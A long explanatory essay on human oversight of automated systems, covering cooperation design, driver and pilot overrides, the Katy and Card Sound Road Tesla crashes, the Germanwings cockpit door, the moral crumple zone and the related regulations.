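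Tracing the second failure forward leads to two opposite dangers. After several incomprehensible recommendations, the controller may ignore the system even when it is right, or accept its advice without understanding it. Tracing the failure back leads to causes that can be addressed, such as unusual data or an output that reacts to tiny changes. Designers could, for example, have the system keep its recommendation unless a new order saves at least two minutes, warn the controller when conditions approach the limits of the design, or watch for controllers who accept almost everything.

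For the Dutch trains, the second step would have required someone to draw the link between the traffic software and the two kinds of controller. That might have exposed the change of roles before anyone built the simulator. But the method depends on what the team puts in the diagram. A team that doesn't know that traffic controllers absorb small delays will leave this out and miss any failure there. Larwood and colleagues illustrate the method with a hypothetical case and don't test whether it finds more problems than an ordinary safety analysis.

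### Is it worth the cost?

Designing for cooperation takes effort before anyone knows whether the technology will succeed, which was one reason for postponing such questions at Schiphol. Cooperation also takes time during operation, because people have to inform and check their partners. Pacaux-Lemoine and Vanderhaegen (2013), in *Towards Levels of Cooperation*, accept this and propose assessing the benefits, costs and possible losses of each form of cooperation. Some tasks, such as deploying an airbag, need no cooperation and therefore no common work space.

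For systems that rely on a person, a team can limit the cost by starting with diagrams and moving to simulators when the design is more certain. Discovering a mismatch of roles is presumably cheaper in a simulator than on a working railway, but neither the rail study nor the student experiments measured the saving.

The participants are another weakness. Engineering students given a half-hour presentation and 15 minutes of practice can reveal that a display is confusing, but not how a supervisor with ten years in the plant would use it. They also had little chance to develop know-how-to-cooperate, which depends on working with a partner over time. The null results may therefore underestimate what the aids could do. The rail study used professionals, but they were test drivers who had tried automatic trains before. Long trials with ordinary staff would be more informative than another ten-minute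 test.

### Can users help to design work that does not exist yet?

People often judge a new system by the job they know. One of the 26 rail participants declined to rank the conditions because automatic operation seemed too far off to have an opinion about. Others may answer confidently but find they were wrong once they have used the system.

The usual remedy is to let people experience a version of the future work. *The machine as a partner* describes PRODEC, a method that combines scenarios with simulations in which people take part while the system is still in development. Researchers used it to design virtual assistants for fighter pilots. The simulations revealed functions that nobody had specified, which helped the researchers redesign the assistants. The Dutch controllers also discovered the change in their roles by doing the work.

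A simulation still contains only the situations that somebody thought to include. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, extend this point into a criticism of human factors as a whole. They argue that the discipline has treated people as unreliable machine parts and tried to reduce their variability through training, procedures, design and automation. Since work as done always differs from work as imagined, they say, the system works only because people adapt. In their view, designers end up relying on a "Worker-as-Imagined", who obeys most of the time and becomes creative when the design fails. This worker resembles the magic human, but Hollnagel and Dekker place part of the blame on the discipline meant to prevent the problem.

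In one example from operating theatres, anaesthetic teams with a new monitoring system had to label and reset its channels and rearrange the screen before every operation so that they could follow rapid changes in blood pressure. They came to call the result the "normal" screen, although the machine never started up that way.

The criticism also applies to cooperation methods. A grid of what a supervisor can know is itself imagined work, and a team that treats it as complete will repeat the mistake. But this is a better reason to keep observing after installation than to abandon the grid, because someone still has to decide what the screen displays and who can overrule whom. Hollnagel and Dekker themselves recommend asking workers which obstacles the organisation puts in their way and why they do the job differently from the plan. A design team can ask these questions early and repeatedly,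 but it also has to judge the answers, since not every adaptation is safe.

### Should the machine be a teammate?

Some researchers go further and describe autonomous machines as peers that can ask for help to reach their own objectives. Pacaux-Lemoine, in *Human-machine cooperation*, asks how a kind of "complicity" could emerge between people and machines. But the definition of cooperation requires only that each side detects interference and deals with it, which a fairly simple machine can do.

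The word "teammate" also suggests an equality that these systems don't have. In the factory cell, the supervisor keeps authority and responsibility even for functions that only machines perform. Dutch train drivers expected that they would be held responsible for the automation's errors. A human colleague can refuse an order, explain a mistake and share the blame. An operator who expects this of a machine may check it less carefully than they should.

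The language of cooperation is still useful to designers because it leads them to ask what the machine can know about the person, which the Fitts list omits. For operators, it is probably safer to compare the machine to a horse than to a teammate. A good rider learns what a particular horse will do, feels when it is uneasy and knows where not to loosen the reins.

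## How can users keep the power to intervene without misusing it?

An override, a user's action that takes precedence over the automation, can prevent an accident or cause one. The captain of flight 1549 could choose to land on the river because no software restricted him to runways, but a pilot with the same freedom can fly an aircraft into a mountain. Removing the override would rule out such rescues, but if designers leave it unrestricted, they have to trust everyone who will ever use it.

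### Misuse, disuse and abuse

In 1997 Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished between the use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. Use means choosing to switch automation on or off. Misuse means relying on it so much that people stop checking it. Disuse means neglecting automation that would help, often because false alarms have taught people to ignore it. Abuse means designers or managers automating a task without due regard for how this affects the people working with the machine. Leaving an unsolved problem to the magic human is abuse in this sense. Abuse can also lead to misuse or disuse, as when a misleading product name encourages drivers to stop watching the road.

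In everyday speech, "misuse" also covers deliberate harm, and people often apply it to honest mistakes. Over-reliance, mistakes and deliberate harm need different remedies because the people involved want and believe different things. An over-reliant driver thinks the car will cope, and needs either a reason to watch the road or a car that works only where it can cope. A driver who presses the accelerator instead of the brake already wants to stop, so a reminder to pay attention comes too late. That driver needs pedals that are hard to confuse, or a car that doesn't carry out an absurd command. Someone who intends harm already understands the controls, and a clearer display might even help them.

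Surveys can blur these differences. Claims Journal's *Misuse of Driver-Assistance Systems Biggest Risk to Road Safety, Survey Finds* (2026) reports that 30% of more than 1,000 transport specialists named "human misunderstanding or misuse" of driver assistance as the leading cause of safety problems. Two-thirds also thought that advertising overstated what the systems can do, which is closer to abuse than to misuse. A brake manufacturer financed the survey, which measured opinion rather than crashes.

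### The crash at Katy

On 19 June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing Martha Avila, 76. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and then overridden it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone.

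In *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother’s living room*, Condon (2026) reports that the driver told police the self-driving software was on. This doesn't contradict the data, because pressing the accelerator does not switch the system off. According to the criminal complaint, quoted in Covering Katy News' *Tesla Driver Charged With Manslaughter After Fatal Crash Into Katy Home*, the driver then controls the speed while the software continues to steer.

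According to the complaint, the car had signalled and begun a left turn towards the driver's next food delivery. As he pressed harder on the accelerator, the steering wheel straightened and the car continued towards the houses. He held the accelerator fully down for about six seconds and never braked in the final minute. Investigators found no mechanical failure, and hospital tests showed no seizure, stroke or heart attack. His phone contained searches such as "Tesla fsd too timid".

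Prosecutors charged him with manslaughter, but the charge is an allegation, and the NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published its account. It is also unclear why the wheel straightened. According to the headline on Condon's article, a human steered the car, but the NTSB mentions only the accelerator.

If the complaint is right, the driver distrusted the car's speed but may still have relied on its steering, so a single press of the pedal would have combined disuse and misuse. Pressing the wrong pedal by mistake would also explain the six seconds without braking, but it fits less well with the allegation that he had already used the accelerator to override the car at a stop sign. Drivers do make such errors. In December 2026 NHTSA rejected a petition to recall about 2.2 million Teslas for sudden acceleration, and Teslarati's *Tesla gets a big win regarding 2.2 million vehicle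 sudden acceleration recall* quotes its finding that driver error, such as pressing the wrong pedal, was the likely cause of the reported incidents.

### Watching the driver

Attention monitoring is a remedy for over-reliance. A camera or steering-wheel sensor estimates whether the driver is attentive, and the car warns inattentive drivers with increasing urgency. Some systems then stop the driver from using the automation. Tesla, for example, temporarily suspends Full Self-Driving for drivers who repeatedly ignore its warnings.

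Whether a system catches an inattentive driver depends largely on how it adds up the time spent looking away. BlueCruise restarted its count after even the briefest glance at the road. A rule based on the total over the last 30 seconds could have caught the San Antonio driver. But a stricter rule also gives more warnings to drivers who are checking mirrors or reading signs, and false alarms encourage disuse. Drivers also adapt to warnings. In a small IIHS study published in 2024, people using Tesla's Autopilot learned to respond before the reminders escalated, which doesn't necessarily mean that they watched the road more.

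A lock-out gives the whole driving task to someone who has just failed at part of it. This may be reasonable if the driver was reading messages, but if the driver is falling asleep, the car should stop somewhere safe instead. Monitoring attention would not prevent a crash like the Katy one if the driver was looking at the road with his foot on the accelerator.

### Limits on where and how fast

Restricting a system to certain roads or speeds protects even a driver who is asleep, because it doesn't depend on changing the driver's behaviour. It also makes the product less useful, as Mercedes found with its 40 mph motorway system.

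Such a limit may apply only to the software, not to the driver. Claims Journal reports that a Swedish transport authority recommended voting against Tesla's supervised system across Europe unless Tesla stopped the system from exceeding speed limits. Drivers might still be able to exceed them by pressing the accelerator. New cars in the EU have had to include speed assistance since July 2024, but drivers can override that with the pedal too.

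United Nations Regulation 175 limits what drivers can command. It covers technology that detects objects in front of and behind a car and prevents sudden unwanted acceleration, as UN News' *Road safety gets a boost with new UN fix for ‘pedal error’* explains. In Japan, older drivers are eight times more likely than other generations to press the wrong pedal. The regulation entered into force on 23 June 2025, according to the United Nations (2024) treaty record. It targets cars starting from a standstill near an obstacle, so it probably wouldn't have applied at Katy.

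Tesla has begun to let its software intervene to avoid a collision even when someone is driving manually, according to Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026). The software can then override the driver, who needs a way to overrule it if it detects something that isn't there.

### Hard and soft limits on pilots' commands

Aircraft designers have faced the choice between hard and soft limits for decades. Airbus uses hard limits on its computer-controlled airliners. In normal operation, an A320 pilot who pushes the sidestick fully to one side cannot bank the aircraft beyond 67 degrees, and one who pulls it fully back cannot exceed 2.5 times the normal force of gravity. Boeing prefers soft limits. On the 777, the control wheel resists when the pilot banks beyond 35 degrees, but a pilot who pushes harder can continue.

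Hard limits let a pilot react to an emergency with full force, without judging how much the aircraft can bear. Supporters of soft limits reply that damaging the aircraft is sometimes better than hitting the ground. In 1985 the crew of a China Airlines Boeing 747 recovered from a fall of about 30,000 feet by pulling around 5 g, twice the Airbus limit. They damaged the aircraft badly but landed it. But hard limits on bank might have prevented the fall.

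A hard limit also depends on its sensors. In 2008, false angle-of-attack readings caused the computers of a Qantas Airbus A330 to push the nose down twice in cruise, injuring more than 100 people. Comparing the manufacturers' accident records doesn't show which approach is safer, because their aircraft differ in many other ways.

Both approaches mainly protect the aircraft from being flown too steeply, slowly or fast. On 24 March 2015 the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525, an A320, deliberately flew it into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The BEA found that he had set the autopilot to descend from 38,000 feet to 100 feet, the lowest altitude a pilot can select. He also selected 350 knots, the highest speed available, which matches the aircraft's maximum operating speed. The speed limit kept the aircraft from flying too fast, but it did not prevent the autopilot from flying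 it intact into a mountain.

Designers could make the autopilot reject an altitude below the surrounding terrain. This might help a tired pilot who dials in the wrong number, but a pilot who intends to crash could disconnect the autopilot.

### The Germanwings door

The co-pilot changed the altitude less than half a minute after the captain left the cockpit, and the captain could not get back in. Regulators had required reinforced cockpit doors after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the A320's lock was already designed to account for a pilot becoming ill.

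| Action | Result |
|---|---|
| Someone in the cabin enters the normal code | A buzzer sounds for one second, and a pilot can unlock the door |
| Someone in the cabin enters the emergency code | The buzzer sounds for 15 seconds; if nobody in the cockpit responds, the door unlocks for 5 seconds |
| A pilot selects LOCK | The door stays locked and the keypad stops working for 5 minutes, and the pilot can repeat this |

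The emergency code is an override for the crew outside. The LOCK switch overrides that code in case a hijacker has forced someone to reveal it. This priority makes sense if the threat is in the cabin, but it also lets someone alone in the cockpit keep everyone else out. In the roughly six and a half minutes between the recorded request for entry and the impact, the crew called on the interphone and someone struck the door violently.

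The BEA considered fingerprint access, a key that the departing pilot would carry, and moving the cockpit door so that the toilet was inside the secure area. It recommended none of them because they would weaken security, or add cost with little or no security benefit. It concluded that a door cannot address a risk that could be present on both sides.

Its main recommendations concerned the pilot's health. The co-pilot had symptoms of psychosis, and doctors had given him sick notes, but nobody told his employer or the authorities. He probably feared losing his licence, and he had no insurance against a long-term loss of income. Some countries let pilots fly while taking certain antidepressants under close supervision, which makes it less risky for a pilot to admit to depression. Measures like these may do more to prevent deliberate harm than any redesign of the controls.

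### A second person

Three days after the crash, EASA recommended that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times, or take equivalent measures. When one pilot left, a flight attendant would usually come in. The attendant could open the door, and the BEA thought that another person's presence might interrupt a suicidal pilot's narrowed thinking. But it also noted that some pilots had deliberately crashed aircraft with a colleague beside them.

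Australia's regulator found that the second person in this arrangement could distract the pilot, touch switches by accident and be missing from the cabin when needed, according to Transportation Today. The arrangement also complicated access to the cockpit and increased the risk of an intrusion. EASA (2016) surveyed how well its recommendation was working, and in July of that year let airlines decide based on their own risk assessments, as Werfelman reports.

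EASA's *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026), issued on 18 May, again makes the two-person arrangement the preferred approach, though still not mandatory. The main concern is now that a pilot might fall ill, rather than commit murder. On a Lufthansa flight in 2024, for example, the co-pilot lost consciousness while the captain was out of the cockpit, and nobody was in control for about ten minutes. EASA cites experience in the United States, China, Japan and at European airlines as evidence that the benefits outweigh the new risks, but gives no figures.

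The new advice is much more specific about the second person's role. That person operates the door, keeps away from the controls, does not sit in a pilot's seat and knows how to raise the alarm. A flight attendant in this role needs more than 12 months' experience with the airline and training in what to do if the pilot collapses. The senior attendant should stay in the cabin. The advice takes account of several of the Australian objections. Rutten and colleagues assessed a proposal for one pilot to fly alone during the cruise, which the advice makes harder to justify unless someone else sits with that pilot.

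Asking the same person to confirm a command takes less effort than involving a second person. It can catch a slip such as an extra zero, but someone who has misunderstood the situation will confirm the mistake. If confirmation requests appear too often, people approve them without thinking, as users of AI agents do. Confirmation also takes time, so it suits an instruction to shut down a production line for maintenance better than an emergency stop.

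### Keeping a record

A log can help investigators distinguish error, recklessness and a fault, though it can't stop an override. At Katy, investigators had pedal, steering and speed data, and video. Outsiders know much less about a May 2026 crash in Clute, Texas, where a Tesla left the road at a recorded 104 mph and its driver died. According to Pplware's *Tesla confirma*, Tesla confirmed to NHTSA that driver assistance was on, but the crash description and software version were withheld from the public as confidential business information. The driver may have fallen ill and pressed the pedal involuntarily, but the public data cannot show whether he did.

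A record can prevent harm only if someone sees it in time. On the flight before the Germanwings crash, the co-pilot selected 100 feet several times while the captain was out of the cockpit. The aircraft's path didn't change, so nobody noticed. The aircraft was transmitting the selected altitude and French radar could receive it, but in March 2015 controllers' screens did not display it.

Collecting more data also gives employers new opportunities to misuse it. *Design and Use of Human Operator Digital Twins in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems*, a paper on digital models of workers, includes an example of how an apparently beneficial process can serve harmful purposes. In a factory, for instance, a log meant to reveal bad routing could become a ranking of the staff who intervene most, which would give them a reason not to intervene.

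### Overrides that end by themselves

Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, proposes interventions as an alternative to the emergency stop and the off switch. An intervention changes an automated process for a limited time or a single case, after which the system returns to normal. Herrmann's example is emergency braking in lorries. A car joining a motorway just in front of a lorry can trigger unwanted braking, so some drivers switch the system off and forget to switch it on again. An intervention button would suspend emergency braking for a set time and signal when it was working again.

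Herrmann ranks interventions on six levels by how much planning they need. Pausing a parking manoeuvre while children pass is at the lowest level. The next levels are taking over the controls for a while, temporarily changing a rule or threshold, and experimenting to see what a change does. The highest levels involve changes that take effect later or that influence several linked processes. The ranking is based on a theory of how people plan actions and has not been tested in experiments.

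The system should also record interventions. If lorry drivers press the button at every motorway entrance, engineers should change the braking system instead of expecting drivers to keep correcting it. Managers have to decide who may intervene and support those who do, since few employees will reject a machine's decision if they expect to be blamed.

Automatic return keeps users from forgetting to end an intervention, but the system can resume when it shouldn't, as MCAS repeatedly did after pilots had corrected it. Herrmann requires the start and end of an intervention to be clear to everyone affected. For a system that moves a vehicle, this seems as important as the time limit, and the user should also be able to extend the intervention. No complete interface of this kind exists yet, and the exceptional situations it is meant for are hard to reproduce in a laboratory.

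### Controls that move

Touchscreens can make an override hard to find or easy to trigger by accident. *Bring Buttons Back* (Goedicke, Sirkin and colleagues, 2026) cites the collision of the warship USS John S. McCain, where touchscreen menus obscured the steering and throttle controls, and reports of Volkswagens accelerating because of touch-sensitive buttons on the steering wheel. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, now gives its top rating only to cars with physical controls for some essential functions.

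Goedicke and colleagues want buttons and switches that the machine can move as well as the person. A switch would flip when the automation changed a setting, so its position would always show the current state. A button could become hard to press or disappear when using it would be unsafe, and a button the operator might need could rise from the panel. For example, the button that connects a generator to the grid would become easier to press as the generator came into step with the grid. In a chemical plant, the cover over the emergency stop could open when conditions became unstable.

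These ideas exist only as early prototypes, and each way of discouraging an action has its own risk. If a button disappears, which is a hard limit, a faulty sensor could remove it just when someone needs it. A button that resists being pressed is a soft limit, like Boeing's control wheel, and leaves the final choice to the operator. But pressing hard doesn't reliably show that the operator intends the action. A driver who presses the accelerator by mistake and feels the car surge may push even harder, thinking it is the brake.

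### Depending on a close partner

An override can also lose its value without anyone restricting it. In *Ethical risks of human-machine symbiosis in industry 4.0*, Pacaux-Lemoine and Trentesaux examine systems whose support would be so useful that some researchers call the relationship symbiotic. They apply the cooperation approach to three factory cases to identify ethical risks and remove or reduce them.

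Such close coupling can make supervisors dependent on the system. A supervisor who has followed a planning aid for two years can still press the button that rejects its plan, but may have no plan of their own to replace it. Regular practice without the aid, which Bainbridge recommended for manual control, would help supervisors maintain their planning skills and show whether they can still override the aid effectively. Supervisors could also have a simple backup plan that they can run safely, if slowly, until help arrives.

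### A worked decision: the accelerator

Suppose a team is designing the accelerator override for a partially automated car. Drivers have good reasons to use it, for example when the car hesitates at a clear junction. The team could separate a brief correction, in which the car continues to steer, from a full takeover, in which the driver holds the wheel and presses the pedal past a point of firm resistance. The figures below are only starting points for testing.

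| | Brief correction | Full takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it? | The person in the driver's seat, if they have been watching the road | The person in the driver's seat, without further conditions |
| In which states? | Up to 5 mph above the speed limit, and not towards a detected obstacle | Any |
| For how long? | While the pedal is down, for up to 10 seconds; a tone then announces the return to the car's own speed | Until the driver switches the automation on again |
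| What trace does it leave? | Place, speed and pedal position, without the driver's name, so that engineers can see where the car is too timid | Pedal, steering, brakes and warnings from 30 seconds before, available to the driver and to crash investigators |

On a street like the one in Katy, a driver who only pressed the pedal would reach 35 mph at most, and the car would keep steering. At that speed, the car has less than a quarter of the kinetic energy it has at 73 mph, and hard braking stops it in about 15 metres instead of 67.

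The full takeover has to work in any state because the car may block a necessary action, whether or not its information is correct. A driver trapped on a level crossing may need to break through the barrier, which the sensors correctly identify as an obstacle. An outdated map could impose a 30 mph limit on someone joining a motorway. Drivers need to know about the firm step before they face such a situation, so the dealer should let buyers try it.

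The design is weakest when a startled driver grips the wheel and stamps on the wrong pedal, because the car could treat this as a deliberate takeover. The team would have to test this with ordinary drivers who don't expect it, and might need to add automatic braking that the driver could cancel with a second press. Someone who wants to speed can still do so by taking the wheel, as in any ordinary car. Preventing that would require a hard limit on speed during manual driving, which the EU imposes on heavy lorries but not on cars.

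## Who is held responsible when the user fails as the fallback?

Even a carefully designed override will sometimes end in a crash, and someone then has to take responsibility. Police, reporters and courts usually look first at the person at the controls, because that person was the last to act, or fail to act, before the accident.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones*. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside from the full force. In a moral crumple zone, the operator takes the blame for a failure of the whole system, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish doesn't claim that anyone has to plan this.

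She argues that automation spreads control among designers, managers, regulators and software, while the rules on responsibility stay much the same. US aviation law still makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, however much of the flight the computers handle. Certification adds to the problem because an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so when a takeover fails, the pilot is the only one left to blame. Journalists then write of "human error", generally meaning the operator's error and not the designer's.

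Elish applies this to the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979, workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off part of the cooling system. The reactor shut down automatically, as it should have, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct reading of the water level in the reactor, so they inferred it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they concluded that there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

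Two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. A presidential commission wrote that it would have been a minor incident "except for human failures". The commission also found systemic problems and called for better design of the equipment operators use. Plant managers had known about the clogging for weeks and had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

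The case only partly supports Elish. The operators had plenty of control over the pumps, and using it made the accident much worse. They lacked the information to use it well, so "limited control" does not quite describe their position. The official inquiry also looked well beyond the operators, so her evidence is stronger on how the first headlines assigned blame than on the final verdict. She chose famous accidents rather than a representative sample, and she writes about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability.

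Elish also offers a counterexample to the moral crumple zone. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses. Its display indicated that no dose had been delivered, so technicians repeated the treatment. The press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians could not have seen the fault, and that the story became public nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. She expects moral crumple zones where an accident makes news at once and people can see that the operator could have intervened. Most crashes of partially automated cars meet both conditions.

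The Uber crash in Tempe fits it closely. Within days the police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and that the operator might face charges. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company. The operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation, although the NTSB had also faulted Uber.

### Some users are at fault

Some operators arguably deserve the blame they get. The Uber operator was looking at her phone, and the BlueCruise driver in Philadelphia was drunk. A badly designed car doesn't excuse either of them, and users would have less reason to be careful if responsibility always shifted to the designers.

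Elish can accept most of this, since she agrees that it is reasonable to hold people accountable. The remaining dispute is over how much of the blame belongs to the user. In many civil cases, a jury can decide this by assigning each party a percentage of the responsibility and dividing the damages accordingly. A Miami jury did this in Benavides v. Tesla in August 2025.

### The crash on Card Sound Road

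On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S home to Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a Level 2 system. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out what the two sides agreed and disputed about the crash.

The car's cruise control was limited to 45 mph on that road. McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph while the car kept steering, much as prosecutors allege happened at Katy. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The road ended at a T-junction with a stop sign, which he could have seen from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at his speed. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it gave no audible warning and did not brake. It hit the Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon,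 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. She died and he was severely injured.

McGee's own statements suggested that he was at fault. He told the emergency operator, "I wasn't looking." He agreed that detecting a stop sign was his job and that nothing had prevented him from avoiding the crash. But he also said he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle.

The evidence against Tesla concerned what it knew and allowed. Tesla stated in the manual that the steering feature was only for motorways and similar roads, but its software let drivers use it on a two-lane country road. In three months of ownership, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts", in which the car disabled Autopilot because he was inattentive. He often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and carried on with Autopilot. On the final drive, he already had one strikeout and was one warning away from another. Tesla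 recorded all this but did not significantly restrict his use of the system.

Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom dismissed two of the four claims and allowed the claims of defective design and failure to warn to proceed. She wrote that McGee's careless driving did not automatically make him solely responsible, and that owners might have trouble finding information about the risks in a manual on the car's touchscreen (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*).

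### Dividing the blame

The jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. McGee had settled separately with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). The figure for Tesla's share of the damages is from Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), and the estate's total below is calculated from it.

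| | Total harm | Tesla's part |
|---|---|---|
| Dillon Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Estate of Naibel Benavides Leon | about $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Punitive damages | not divided | $200 million |
| Sum owed by Tesla | | about $243 million |

The percentages apply only to compensation. Punitive damages punish a defendant's own conduct, so the jury did not reduce them for McGee's part. As a result, the party found one-third responsible owes nearly twice the value the jury put on all the harm.

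Tesla (2025) asked the judge to set the verdict aside. It argued that McGee alone caused the crash and that no car in 2019 could have prevented it. The plaintiffs' experts had identified three missing safeguards: software that restricts Autopilot to suitable roads, a camera that watches the driver, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. Tesla replied that no comparable car had all three, but General Motors already sold Super Cruise with two of them, a driver-facing camera and a restriction to mapped motorways.

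Tesla's argument about causation is harder to answer. The plaintiffs' own experts conceded that restricting Autopilot would not have stopped McGee from pressing the accelerator, and that he might have reached for his phone in any car. One of them thought that a later recall, which tightened Tesla's controls on inattentive drivers, would "probably" have prevented the crash, because the car would probably have suspended him from Autopilot by then. The jury had to decide what McGee would have done under tighter supervision. It assigned Tesla 33% of the fault, a judgement that can't be checked the way a measurement can.

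In February 2026 Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to reverse the judgment, or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek. The cut would still leave Tesla owing about $170 million. The plaintiffs answered in September that McGee had been misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November Tesla was still urging the court to vacate the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

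The punitive damages look like the most vulnerable part. In February 2025, a Florida appeals court barred them in a suit over another fatal 2019 Tesla crash because the driver's widow had not shown that the company likely knew its system would cause death or serious injury (Capriel, 2025, *Tesla Wins Punitive Damages Appeal In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit*). Tesla says the federal court must follow that decision.

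Benavides was also unusual because the victims were bystanders, whereas most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers. Marquette Law School notes that a driver who was 67% at fault would recover nothing from Tesla in most US states. In the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Dividing the blame can therefore leave the user bearing the whole loss, even when a jury finds the manufacturer a third at fault.

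### Does the law require a capable user?

A court divides the blame after a crash, but rules also set conditions beforehand. Some require a user who is able to take over from the system, while others only make someone responsible. The US rule on the pilot in command only assigns responsibility, although separate rules cover pilots' training and the information they get in the cockpit.

| Rule | Operative words | What the rule requires for the user | If the user fails |
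|---|---|---|---|
| US pilot-in-command rule | The pilot is "directly responsible" | Nothing in the rule itself | The pilot answers for it |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People can "effectively" oversee the system | Means to understand it, disregard its output and stop it | The article provides no automatic fallback |
| EU Machinery Regulation | "avoiding monitoring that requires lengthy concentration" | Work and displays that suit the operator | The ergonomic rules don't say |
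| UN Regulation 157 | A stop begins "earliest 10 s" after the request | A car that checks the driver is available and gives them time | The car stops by itself |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | A person "in position to exercise control" | A clear request and enough time to respond | The car must deal with it safely |

Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a "high-risk" AI system be able to understand its limits, notice when it is behaving oddly and remain aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These requirements go well beyond putting a "human in the loop". But Article 14 sets no test of whether a particular person can step in within the time available, so a company could meet much of it by providing documents and a stop button.

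Article 14 also does not apply yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Even then, Article 14 will not apply directly to cars, aircraft or trains, because the Act leaves these to their own safety laws. Under the political agreement on the amendment, machinery was to be treated similarly, with the European Commission adding AI requirements through machinery law.

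The Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027, therefore matters more for a factory. Like the old directive, it advises against monitoring that needs lengthy concentration, which is almost exactly the job that Bainbridge thought people could not do. The regulation adds that machines with self-evolving behaviour should, where relevant, show operators what they are going to do and why. The simulated shuttles in Pacaux-Lemoine and colleagues' factory cell could not easily have done this. However, these are principles for reducing fatigue and stress, and a manufacturer can take them into account without removing the monitoring.

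UN Regulation 157, from 2020, covers Level 3 automated lane keeping, now at up to 130 km/h. The car must check that the driver is in the seat, belted and responsive, using signs such as blinking or deliberate movement. It must keep driving while it waits for the driver to respond to a takeover request. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request, and stops with its hazard lights on. A severe fault can trigger the manoeuvre earlier. The checks show that the driver is awake, but not that the driver knows what is happening on the road. The regulation compensates for this by not relying on the driver alone.

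Later UN rules extend the approach to Level 2 systems and to automated driving in general. For Level 2, Regulation 171, in force since 2024, requires cars to monitor whether drivers are engaged and to warn them with increasing urgency, but the driver stays responsible throughout. In January 2026 a UN working party approved draft rules for automated driving, including cars with no driver. Manufacturers would have to present a safety case, a reasoned argument backed by evidence that the system is safe enough, and report on the system's performance in service. If a car can hand control back to the user, its safety case would have to cover what happens when the user doesn't take over.

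The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 ties responsibility most closely to control. While an approved self-driving feature is on, the person in the driving seat becomes the "user-in-charge" and is immune from prosecution for how the car drives. A company is held responsible for that instead. The user must still be fit to drive, and becomes responsible again after taking over or when the time allowed for doing so runs out. If regulators allow 10 seconds and many people need 15, the Act could create a small moral crumple zone. The government plans to bring the full Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

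None of this would have helped McGee, because British law treats a Level 2 driver as an ordinary driver. But the Act also restricts marketing that could make people think a car drives itself when it has not been approved to do so.

### What the NTSB asked for

The US has no federal requirement for driver monitoring in Level 2 cars. After investigating the two BlueCruise crashes, the NTSB (2026) made six new recommendations in letters dated 14 April 2026. These would bring the US closer to requiring a capable driver.

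- The Department of Transportation should issue guidelines for partial automation, covering driver engagement, misuse, maximum speeds and how the system works with features such as emergency braking.
- NHTSA should require Level 2 cars to notify the manufacturer of serious crashes.
- NHTSA should also require them to record whether the system was available and on, what alerts it gave and which faults it had.
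- NHTSA should require driver monitoring that adds up short glances away and can tell a look at the road from a look at a phone held in front of it.
- Ford should make the same improvements to monitoring in its new cars.
- Ford should require emergency braking to be on during BlueCruise, and limit how far drivers can set the car above the speed limit.

Most of these would help the driver or improve the evidence available after a crash. None calls for Ford's cars to stop for a stationary vehicle when travelling at motorway speed, though a lower maximum speed would reduce how much the driver has to compensate for.

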